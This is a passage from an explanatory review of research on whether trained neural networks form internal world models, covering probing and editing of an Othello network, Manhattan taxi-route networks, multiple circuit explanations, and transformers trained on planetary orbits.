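In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current board, which depends on all the earlier moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one, without any information about the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The researchers also trained a network with no games that began with one of the opening moves, which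 removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. Memorising games can't explain this, but legal moves alone don't show whether the network keeps track of the board.

To find out, the researchers froze the network, ran it on many games and recorded the 512 activation values at a given layer after each move. They then trained a probe to predict from these values whether each square was empty, black or white, and tested it on positions it had not been trained on. A linear probe misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% for the best layer of an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 25.4% for an untrained network.

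The linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "the opponent's" on white's turns, so no single weighted sum can convert ownership into color. A linear probe for "mine", "the opponent's" or "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, because the network may encode it in a different form.

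### Editing the board

Even a perfect probe score shows only that the information is present, and the network might never use it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the board inside the network:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square.
2. They adjusted the activity in the later layers until the probe reported a different disc on that square.
3. They let the network finish its calculation.
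4. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it left out.

Across 1,000 positions that can occur in real games, the edit reduced the network's average number of errors, judged against the changed board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible positions are especially good evidence, because the network can't have memorised the moves that follow them. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results by simply adding one of the linear probe's directions to the activity at each layer.

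Edits can also mislead. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that an edit may change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. Comparing an edit with random edits of the same size at least shows whether the chosen direction matters.

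The network probably uses some rules of thumb along with its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once most squares are full. But editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network was still using it.

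Later work has strengthened the evidence that networks trained on Othello represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. But the original network doesn't follow the rules perfectly. Its top prediction is almost always legal, but in *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

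### What a probe score is worth

A probe can succeed because the quantity is easy to work out from the input. In Othello, someone who knows which player placed each disc, and ignores every change of colour, can correctly label 80% of squares as black, white or empty. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls a score of this kind the floor. The ceiling is the best possible score given the whole input, which is 100% in Othello because the moves determine the board. The share of the gap that a probe closes is

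(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg calculates how much of the gap between a floor and a perfect score of 1 each probe closes. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, below its floor of 0.80, so the result is (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or −0.30. Its score is therefore no evidence that the network tracks changes of colour. The probe for "mine" and "the opponent's" scored 0.99 with a floor of 0.81, and closed 92% of the gap when calculated from unrounded scores.

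Garg applied the same check to well-known findings about large language models, calculating each floor from the wording of the input alone. The scores for places are R² values, and the others are accuracies.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.61 | about 0.88–0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training only on comparisons of numbers | 0.49 | 0.97 |
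| A user's age, gender, education or economic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The evidence from the world map and the test of truth is good. The New York scores are no better than those obtained from the spelling of the names alone. In the conversations used to test for user attributes, the users were role-played and the text was written to reveal the attribute, so researchers can't tell from the scores whether the models represent it.

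The baseline depends on which simple features a researcher thinks to include. Li and colleagues pointed out, when defining a "learned" world model, that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some facts, including geography. A baseline that uses only spelling would miss that information.

The other problem is that the probe itself may learn the task. If the network's activity preserves the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the board from it, even if the network never does. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in which researchers train the same probe on the same activity but with arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word in the vocabulary. Nothing in training would lead the network to represent these categories, so any success comes from the probe's own ability to memorise. If a probe scores 97% on the real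 task and 95% on the control, the result is weak evidence that the network represents what the probe is testing for. A control score of 60% would make that evidence much stronger.

Another control is to run the probe on an untrained network's activity. The powerful Othello probe then got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so it couldn't work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. This control isn't conclusive, because training might make the list of moves easier to read without producing a board. The edits are better evidence because they test whether the network's predictions depend on what the probe found.

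### The taxi network

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking one move at a time can miss serious faults. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

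The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The researchers gave transformers an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and trained them to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations.

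The researchers then tested whether the networks' answers fitted a single map. Two routes should allow the same continuations if they lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, and different ones otherwise. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a network's chosen turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
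|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same state gets the same continuations (perfect score 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Continuations distinguish different states (perfect score 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid rides with 10% of turns replaced | 6% | 100% |
| Valid rides with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 51% |

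Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. They kept the intersections in their true positions and used real streets wherever they could, but they still had to add streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made errors. These routes gave a much more accurate map, so the network's errors were not just random.

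The same tests showed a difference between two Othello networks that had seemed similar. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it broke down when the researchers forced unexpected moves.

### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi networks had not recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and concluded instead that it holds an accurate map but sometimes fails to track the current position on it.

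Researchers first calculated the network's average activity at each intersection. By finding the average closest to the current activity, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also trained linear probes to predict which intersection a given move would lead to. At intersections left out of training, the probes were right for 89% of legal moves, so the network seems to represent the streets as well as the intersections.

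To test whether the network uses these positions, the researchers then chose cases in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They replaced the network's activity for the taxi's position with its activity for another intersection, from which a different move would reach the destination. The network chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It chose that move in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit.

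The network failed mostly in situations that were rare in training. Training rides started nine moves from their destination, while the median distance in the map test was 32. When the taxi had made many moves and was still far from its destination, the signal for its true position became weaker. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so the signal for a wrong intersection could then become stronger and make an illegal turn look legal.

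Strengthening the correct signal throughout the tests raised the success rate in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the detour test from 63% to 72%. It also raised the score on the test of whether the network treats the same state alike from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from this second test, the network had located both routes at the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed. The failures came later, as the long continuations took the network into unfamiliar situations.

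The repair was only partial, so the network losing its place may not explain every failure. The new finding also doesn't show that the networks trained on shortest routes learned the right map. In the first of these networks, the same method reliably identified only 13% of intersections, and the probes predicted the next intersection for 24% of moves. Failure on unusual inputs shows that a network is unreliable on those inputs, but not whether it has the wrong map or can't use the right one. Researchers also dispute what the results of another behavioural test mean. This test, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a network on small new tasks to see which regularities it falls back on.

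### When several circuits explain the same network

Researchers can also try to work out the network's full procedure, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They look for a circuit, a set of neurons and connections that carries out a particular task. They typically disable parts one at a time to see which ones affect the answer, then disable all the others and check whether the remaining circuit still gives the right answer. Finally, they describe what each part computes and test that description by editing the network further.

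*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the Othello network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. As Cao and colleagues summarise the research, when a move traps discs, one neuron in an early layer activates and changes their colour on that board. Neurons that detect whether a new disc would trap others are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

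A circuit can pass these tests without being the only explanation. Suppose a network must output 1 if exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1. It has four ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total is negative:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*A* + *B*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1)
- *h*₃ = ReLU(*A* − *B*)
- *h*₄ = ReLU(*B* − *A*)

Its output is ½(*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄), and any value above 0.25 counts as 1. If a researcher keeps only *h*₁ and *h*₂, the output is 0 or 0.5 and the answer is right for all four inputs. This circuit checks for "at least one, but not both". Keeping only *h*₃ and *h*₄ also gives the right answer for every input, but that circuit checks for "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". The two circuits share no neurons and follow different procedures.

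Méloux and others searched for such cases systematically in their 2025 study of very small networks, mentioned earlier. They trained the networks on logical functions like this one. In one network, 85 different circuits reproduced the function perfectly. The circuits had an average of about 536 possible interpretations each as a sequence of logical operations, or 45,543 in total. When the researchers instead started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that more than one algorithm fitted, and that the same algorithm could fit in more than one place.

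One reply is that many of these explanations may be equivalent. For example, *h*₁ stands for "*A* or *B*" if we read an active neuron as "true", and for "neither *A* nor *B*" if we read a silent one as "true", but the mechanism is the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding it, and demonstrates the method on small networks and pretrained language models.

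Stricter criteria can also rule out some explanations. In the example, the full network outputs exactly 1 when one input is 1, while each half outputs 0.5. A researcher who requires a circuit to reproduce the output itself, not just the final answer, would reject both halves and keep all four neurons. Requiring the network to fail when the circuit is removed would also rule out both halves, because each still gives the right answer without the other. Méloux and others add that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it.

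These replies don't remove the problem in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when they search for circuits, and found that the explanations changed. The circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they differed in more than notation.

### Large models and physical data

Researchers usually don't know in advance which quantities a large model represents, so they can't train a probe for each one. Many instead use sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a large collection of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. But the survey still describes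 a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. It also lists a problem with the method, which is that different random seeds can produce different features.

Methods that don't use labels recover only part of what a network has learned, even when the network is small and the rules of its task are known. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal Othello moves by measuring how much the network's activity changed from one move to the next. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of eight sparse autoencoders raised this to about 75%.

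Evidence from networks trained on physical data is less clear than evidence from games. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, studied Walrus, a large network that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials change. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract more than 20,000 features from one layer, then chose which to examine using enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid is rotating. They focused on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. Some features played similar roles in several versions of the flow, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond neatly to the ways physicists normally break down such a flow. Walrus also made systematic errors, such as spreading energy too widely or concentrating it too much, and some of these were associated with changes in which features were active. The study can't establish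 that Walrus lacks the standard physics, because the autoencoder may have missed it or the network may represent it in another layer.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) examines how a network's solution responds to small changes in its training data. The researchers sampled parameter settings near the current one and calculated how the loss would change if the data contained slightly more states with a chosen physical property. For one network, which predicted the movement of particles that fall and collide in a box, this measure changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

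In another experiment, a network learned to generate grid patterns in which occupied squares form a path from bottom to top. The measure indicated that sparser grids would make the path requirement easier to learn, and networks retrained on more of these grids learned it faster. This method can show when an ability appears and which data help produce it, but it doesn't identify the rule the network uses.

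## Does a network that predicts orbits learn the law of gravity?

Orbits are a good test case because researchers can simulate as many as they like and know the true law exactly. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force law both describe orbits correctly and predict where a planet will be next week, but only Newton's law also applies to cannonballs and pendulums. Three groups have trained transformers on orbits and disagree about which description the networks learn.

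### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one sun and up to ten planets, which obeyed Newton's law but did not pull on one another. The network received the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones.

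On new systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even a simple guess gets a high R² here, because planets move little from one step to the next. Guessing that a planet stays where it is gives a squared error 99.8% smaller than always guessing the average position on its orbit. The network's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that of the stay-put guess one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

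To test whether the network had also learned about the force, the researchers fine-tuned it, training it further on a small new task. The force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a sun of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is a constant. They gave the network the force at 1% of the moments in the orbits of our solar system's eight planets and had it predict the rest. It did badly. A much simpler method did well. It was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted each force from the two most similar moments with known forces. So 1% of the forces was enough for a method that started with the right variables.

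They then fine-tuned the network on about 10,000 solar systems and used a computer to search for a short formula that fit the forces it predicted, a method called symbolic regression. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and called the samples galaxies.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
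| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The second always gives about 0.54, because the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the mass of our sun, which keeps 2.19*m*₁ close to zero.

The evidence doesn't quite support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five samples were drawn at random from the same test systems, so the network should have given similar results in all of them, whether it had one consistent but wrong rule or many local ones. The five unrelated formulas more likely arose because the network's predictions were poor and the search found nothing stable in them. The search itself works, because it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied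 it to the simpler method's predictions.

The larger experiment was also harder for the network than for the simpler method. The planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, and no network can work out a planet's own mass from its positions, because that mass hardly affects the orbit. The researchers included the forces at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but to use them the network would have had to store a separate scaling factor for each system. But the unknown masses can't explain the failure on our own solar system, where the researchers had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

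### What the inductive bias probe measures

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state of a solar system. The researchers developed the inductive bias probe to test whether a network has learned the whole state. A learner with few examples has to extrapolate, and how it extrapolates depends on its inductive bias. If a network has learned the right world model, its answers after fine-tuning on a few examples should depend only on the true state.

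Their simplest test case is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1 and can step left, step right or stay. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples that pair a sequence of moves with the label of its final position.
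3. Collect the copy's labels for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Two sequences that end at the same position should always get the same label, while two that end at different positions should get different labels about half the time. Vafa and colleagues turn each requirement into a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For orbits, the labels were weighted sums of the true state variables. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar states. A version with only two bodies of similar mass in each system gave nearly the same result, and this time the formula search returned a force that falls exponentially with distance.

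The table compares four networks on the line and on Othello. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and Mamba-2 also carries a state from step to step.

| Network | Line: same state treated alike | Line: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
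| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the trained networks chose legal moves every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Their probe scores on the line were high with only two positions and fell as more were added. The transformer scored lowest.

The networks seem to group states partly by which moves are legal next, which is all they need to know to minimize the loss on the next move. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and the trained transformer scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

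But the probe also misses some of what a network learns in training. The trained Othello transformer scored no better on it than an untrained one. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both on a larger dataset to judge which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also do better on such new tasks, giving correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for accuracy on three tasks, without their signs. All three correlations are negative when recalculated from the published scores, so the networks with better combined scores did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score is largely responsible, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks alone. The orbit network's failure to predict forces is therefore more informative than its low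 probe score.

### A map of space from 7,000 tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, into 7,000 intervals. The network treated each interval as a separate token, much as a language model treats a word. Each token started as a list of 768 random numbers that carried no information about its position, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were close together.

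Liu's group took the network that Vafa's group had released and looked for the weighted sum of each token's numbers that came closest to its true coordinate. The best R² was about 0.86. If every token counts equally, the typical error is about 11 Earth–sun distances, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. This map turns a circular orbit into four blurred clouds.

Liu and colleagues argue that the network can't calculate a force from distances if it can't calculate the distances. They acknowledge that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form, which their test would miss. Its accurate predictions show that it can use the tokens somehow. But a law that depends on distance is much easier to learn, and to apply to a new task, when nearby places have similar representations.

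In smaller experiments with waves instead of orbits, the map improved with more training data and got worse with a larger vocabulary. Its error, measured as 1 − R², was proportional to *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *D* is the amount of training data. Doubling the vocabulary therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using more than eight numbers to represent each token hardly helped.

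The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves, so it doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa's group had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu's group found that coordinates did worse because small errors grow when a network predicts many steps ahead. Each prediction becomes an input for the next, and eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit this because the network can choose only from a fixed set of positions.

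To address this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but still required the network to predict the correct next position, so that it learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, networks that used coordinates beat networks that used tokens at every dataset size. Without noise, the coordinate networks could do worse than the token networks on large datasets, which fits what Vafa's group had found.

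### Two positions or a hundred

Better predictions still didn't produce a network that represented force precisely. That depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network can use for each prediction. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a single planet moving around a sun of fixed mass, with orbits that ranged from circles to long ellipses. These data rule out the spring-like law that fits a single circular orbit, because a spring-like force puts the sun at the centre of an ellipse instead of at a focus.

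They then used linear probes to read the force and the numbers that describe the ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation, from each network's activity. The table gives the R² at the best layer.

| Quantity | Context of 100 positions | Context of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

Networks with intermediate context lengths fell in between. Liu's group calls the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context one Newtonian.

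A little algebra explains the short-context result. If Δ*t* is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend that gravity causes. In these simulations Δ*t* is 0.2, so at distance 1 from the sun the bend is about 0.04. A network that receives only two positions must get this bend right to predict the next one accurately, and the bend is proportional to the force.

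This makes the score of 0.999 less surprising. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe could therefore read the force fairly well from any network that kept its two inputs readable and predicted the next position correctly.

A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to all of them and continue the curve. The ellipse is just as true a description of these orbits, and this method is much less sensitive to errors. Suppose each coordinate has a random error of 0.01. The velocity calculated from two positions then has an error of √2 × 0.01/0.2, or about 0.07, in each direction. A planet at distance 1 needs a speed of 1 to follow a circle. At a speed of 1.07, it would take 26% longer to complete an orbit, so a prediction based on that speed would be far off after one orbit.

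With a sun of known mass, four numbers determine the orbit, and 100 positions supply 200 coordinates to estimate them from. A fit to all 200 coordinates has a typical error of about 0.01 × √(4/200), or 0.0014, in each coordinate. The long-context networks did predict more accurately than the short-context ones. The loss measures only errors in position, so training should tend to favour the ellipse when a long history is available.

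Liu concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that world models are not unique. People can predict the path of a ball by extending its curve, without any equations of force. But Newton's law also works on problems where a simple curve fails. For example, three bodies of similar mass can move chaotically, and Newton's law still describes their paths when no ellipse does.

Vafa (2025) had made much the same point when announcing the first study: Newton's laws add little to Kepler's for predicting orbits, but they help with new problems. The two groups therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. A network that has learned Kepler's ellipses could predict orbits almost perfectly and still predict forces badly.

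It is unclear whether the short-context network would do better on new problems. Liu's group suggests that it would, but didn't test it on other kinds of motion. Its training data also included only one solar mass, so it couldn't learn how the force depends on mass. The researchers chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs exactly two positions, but a scientist studying an unknown law wouldn't know which length to choose. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* describes assumptions like the choice of context length as simple and general, and adds that "without them, it is impossible to learn" the law.

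### Did the test damage what it measured?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reject the idea that the original network lacked the force. They argue that fine-tuning changes the network, so the test itself may cause the failure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, froze its parameters and trained a linear probe to predict the force from activity in one of the transformer's later layers. The probe had to use the same weights at every time step.

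They tested this readout and several controls on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Separate linear readout for each time step | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Small nonlinear probe of the frozen network | 22.5% | 0.88 |
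| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The raw positions predicted the force much less accurately than the network's activity did, so the network had partly calculated the force. Separate readouts for each time step were the most accurate, but they can adapt to the force's changing direction and so may do part of the calculation themselves. The nonlinear probe did about as well as the linear one, which suggests the network's representation of force was close to linear.

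Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights in the later layers had changed by about 10%, and the activity in those layers was very different from the original. Among the neurons that had changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed or distance had fallen by about 0.15, while the best correlation with mass had stayed the same. They conclude that fine-tuning erased the changing quantities and kept the constant ones. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

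That explanation is hard to accept as it stands. If the star's mass never changes, the force on a planet depends only on its position, so fine-tuning should be less likely to discard distance than anything else. A fall of 0.15 also seems too small to explain a drop from 0.91 to 0.05.

The comparison has other problems:

- *Different data.* The readout appears to have learned from the varied systems used in the original training, while fine-tuning used systems with a single stellar mass. Some of the difference may therefore come from the data. It can't all come from there, because Vafa's larger experiment used stars of many masses and still failed.
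- *Larger steps.* Internò's group fine-tuned with a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of 0.001. Vafa's group had tried rates up to 0.0005 for the solar-system experiment and found that 0.0002 worked best. Larger steps would be expected to do more damage.
- *Choice of layer.* The researchers chose the layer for the readout by its performance on the same 50 sets of orbits that they used for the final comparison, which makes the readout look somewhat better than it is.

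In a test on our solar system, the readout worked for most planets, but its correlation with the true force was only about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus, the correlation was about 0.8, but the size of its predicted force was off by about 70%. The fine-tuned network did much worse. Its correlation for Jupiter was about −0.9, so its predicted force tended to rise when the true force fell.

The claim that the readout recovers the inverse-square law depends on a formula search like the one in the first study. The best formula contains 0.1/*r*² and a leftover sine term. Another candidate, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), grows as the planet moves away from the sun. The correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that the frozen network contains information about the force, but the formulas are weak evidence that it contains Newton's law.

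### Reading energy from simulated gas

Internò and colleagues also tested networks that predict how gas moves in three simulations: a turbulent layer that cools by radiation, the outer part of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. They tried to read out the gas's total internal energy, which is the energy of its heat, not of its overall motion. For the first two simulations, the table gives the readout for the best of four network designs.

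| Simulation | Network's own prediction error | Error of frozen readout | Error after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 0.20 | 37% | 41% |
| Red supergiant | 0.02 | 18% | 21% |
| Supernova | 0.30–0.40 | 140% | 18% |

The supernova is the best evidence against using fine-tuning to test what a network already knows. All four designs predicted the explosion poorly, and no linear readout could recover the energy from any of them. Yet after fine-tuning the average error was only 18%, although it varied greatly. Fine-tuning must have taught the network most of what it needed. Neither success nor failure after fine-tuning shows whether a network had the knowledge beforehand.

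The successful readouts are less convincing. In the turbulent layer, internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole region, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. The readout of the raw inputs had an error of 59%, but it used a separate weight for every grid point. The readout of the network used the same weights at every point and summed the results. If the readout of the raw inputs had done the same, it could have come close to the internal energy by multiplying the pressure by 1.5. The formula search returned 1.48 times the pressure, but this doesn't show that training built a representation of energy.

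For the red supergiant, the formula was 1.45*P* + 0.42*ρv*², where *P* is pressure, *ρ* is density and *v* is the speed towards or away from the star's centre. The researchers interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of moving gas, and cite its correct units as support. But their search heavily penalised formulas with the wrong units, so almost any term it returned would have had the right ones. In addition, internal energy excludes the energy of overall motion, so the extra term may just be an error.

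Internò's group derived a bound that helps explain when a linear readout should work. The readout's error is at most a multiple of the network's prediction error, plus a multiple of how strongly the quantity curves as the state changes, plus a small term for the length of the time step. The red supergiant shows that accurate prediction isn't enough in practice. One design had a prediction error of 0.09 and a readout error of 26%. Two others predicted better, with errors of 0.05 and 0.04, but their readout errors were above 90%.

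### Reading a force, using it and reusing it

The two later studies used different networks and data, but in both, a network that predicted orbits from a long history contained an approximate representation of the force. The readout of force from Liu's long-context network had an R² of about 0.9. The readout in the experiment by Internò's group had a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.83 at best. Liu's group emphasised that the representation was imprecise, while Internò's group emphasised that it existed.

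Neither result shows that the network uses the force to predict positions. In Liu's simulations the sun's mass is fixed, so the force depends only on the planet's position, which every network receives. Researchers could therefore read the force from a network that fitted ellipses, even if the network didn't use it.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an extreme example of this gap with the simulated cart and pole. They gave a planning program the exact state of the system but added noise to the rule it used to predict the next state. Probes could still read the state perfectly, with an R² of 1, but the program got worse at swinging the pole up.

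Researchers could test whether an orbit network uses the force by editing its internal activity, as in the Othello experiments. They would increase the force represented there and check whether the predicted path bent more sharply towards the sun. None of the three orbit studies reports such an experiment, so it is still unknown whether any of these networks calculates orbits from forces.

Vafa's group set out to measure whether a network can reuse the force on a new task, which is a separate question. Vafa said in the study's announcement that the group had moved from testing networks on a single task, as in the taxi experiments, to testing them on new tasks because people want to use these models for new problems. The first study's result stands by that standard, because someone who fine-tuned the orbit network in the ordinary way would have got bad forces, whatever the network contained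 beforehand.

But how well a network can be reused to predict forces also depends on the method. In the experiment by Internò's group, the same network gave forces within about 25% when the researchers froze its parameters and read the forces out from one layer, but nearly useless ones when they fine-tuned all its parameters. A fair comparison would give both methods the same labelled orbits, tune the learning rate for fine-tuning, and use separate data to choose the readout layer.

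A model can also fail to apply a law that appears in its training text. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Newton's law appeared many times in the training text of all three models, but most of their predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and can't show whether the models failed to recognise the quantity or failed to calculate it.

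## Can two networks give the same outputs from differently organised insides?

A network could predict orbits by extending ellipses or by calculating forces. The two methods give the same predictions for ordinary orbits but different ones for some other kinds of motion. Two networks can also give the same output for every input they can receive, yet compute it differently.

Suppose a network receives a position *x* between −1 and 1 along a strip and must output a brightness of 3|*x*|, so that the strip is dark in the middle and equally bright at both ends. A one-neuron network can calculate |*x*| and multiply it by 3. A two-neuron network can calculate ReLU(*x*), which is active only on the right, and ReLU(−*x*), active only on the left, then multiply each by 3 and add the results. Both networks give the same output at every position. But changing a 3 to a 4 brightens both ends of the strip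 in the one-neuron network and only one end in the two-neuron network.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a representation *fractured* if it stores the same information in two or more places when one copy could be reused, as in the two-neuron network. They call it *entangled* if things that ought to vary separately affect one another. For example, suppose a picture of a face is the sum of a pattern *e* for the eyes and a pattern *m* for the mouth. If one neuron computes *e* and another computes *m*, changing an output weight alters only the eyes or only the mouth. If the neurons compute *e* + *m* and *e* − *m* instead, the network can still draw the same face, but changing either output weight alters both features.

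The opposite of a fractured, entangled representation is a unified factored representation, which stores shared information once and keeps independent information separate. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce the fractured, entangled kind, perhaps even in large models that perform well.

### The Picbreeder skull

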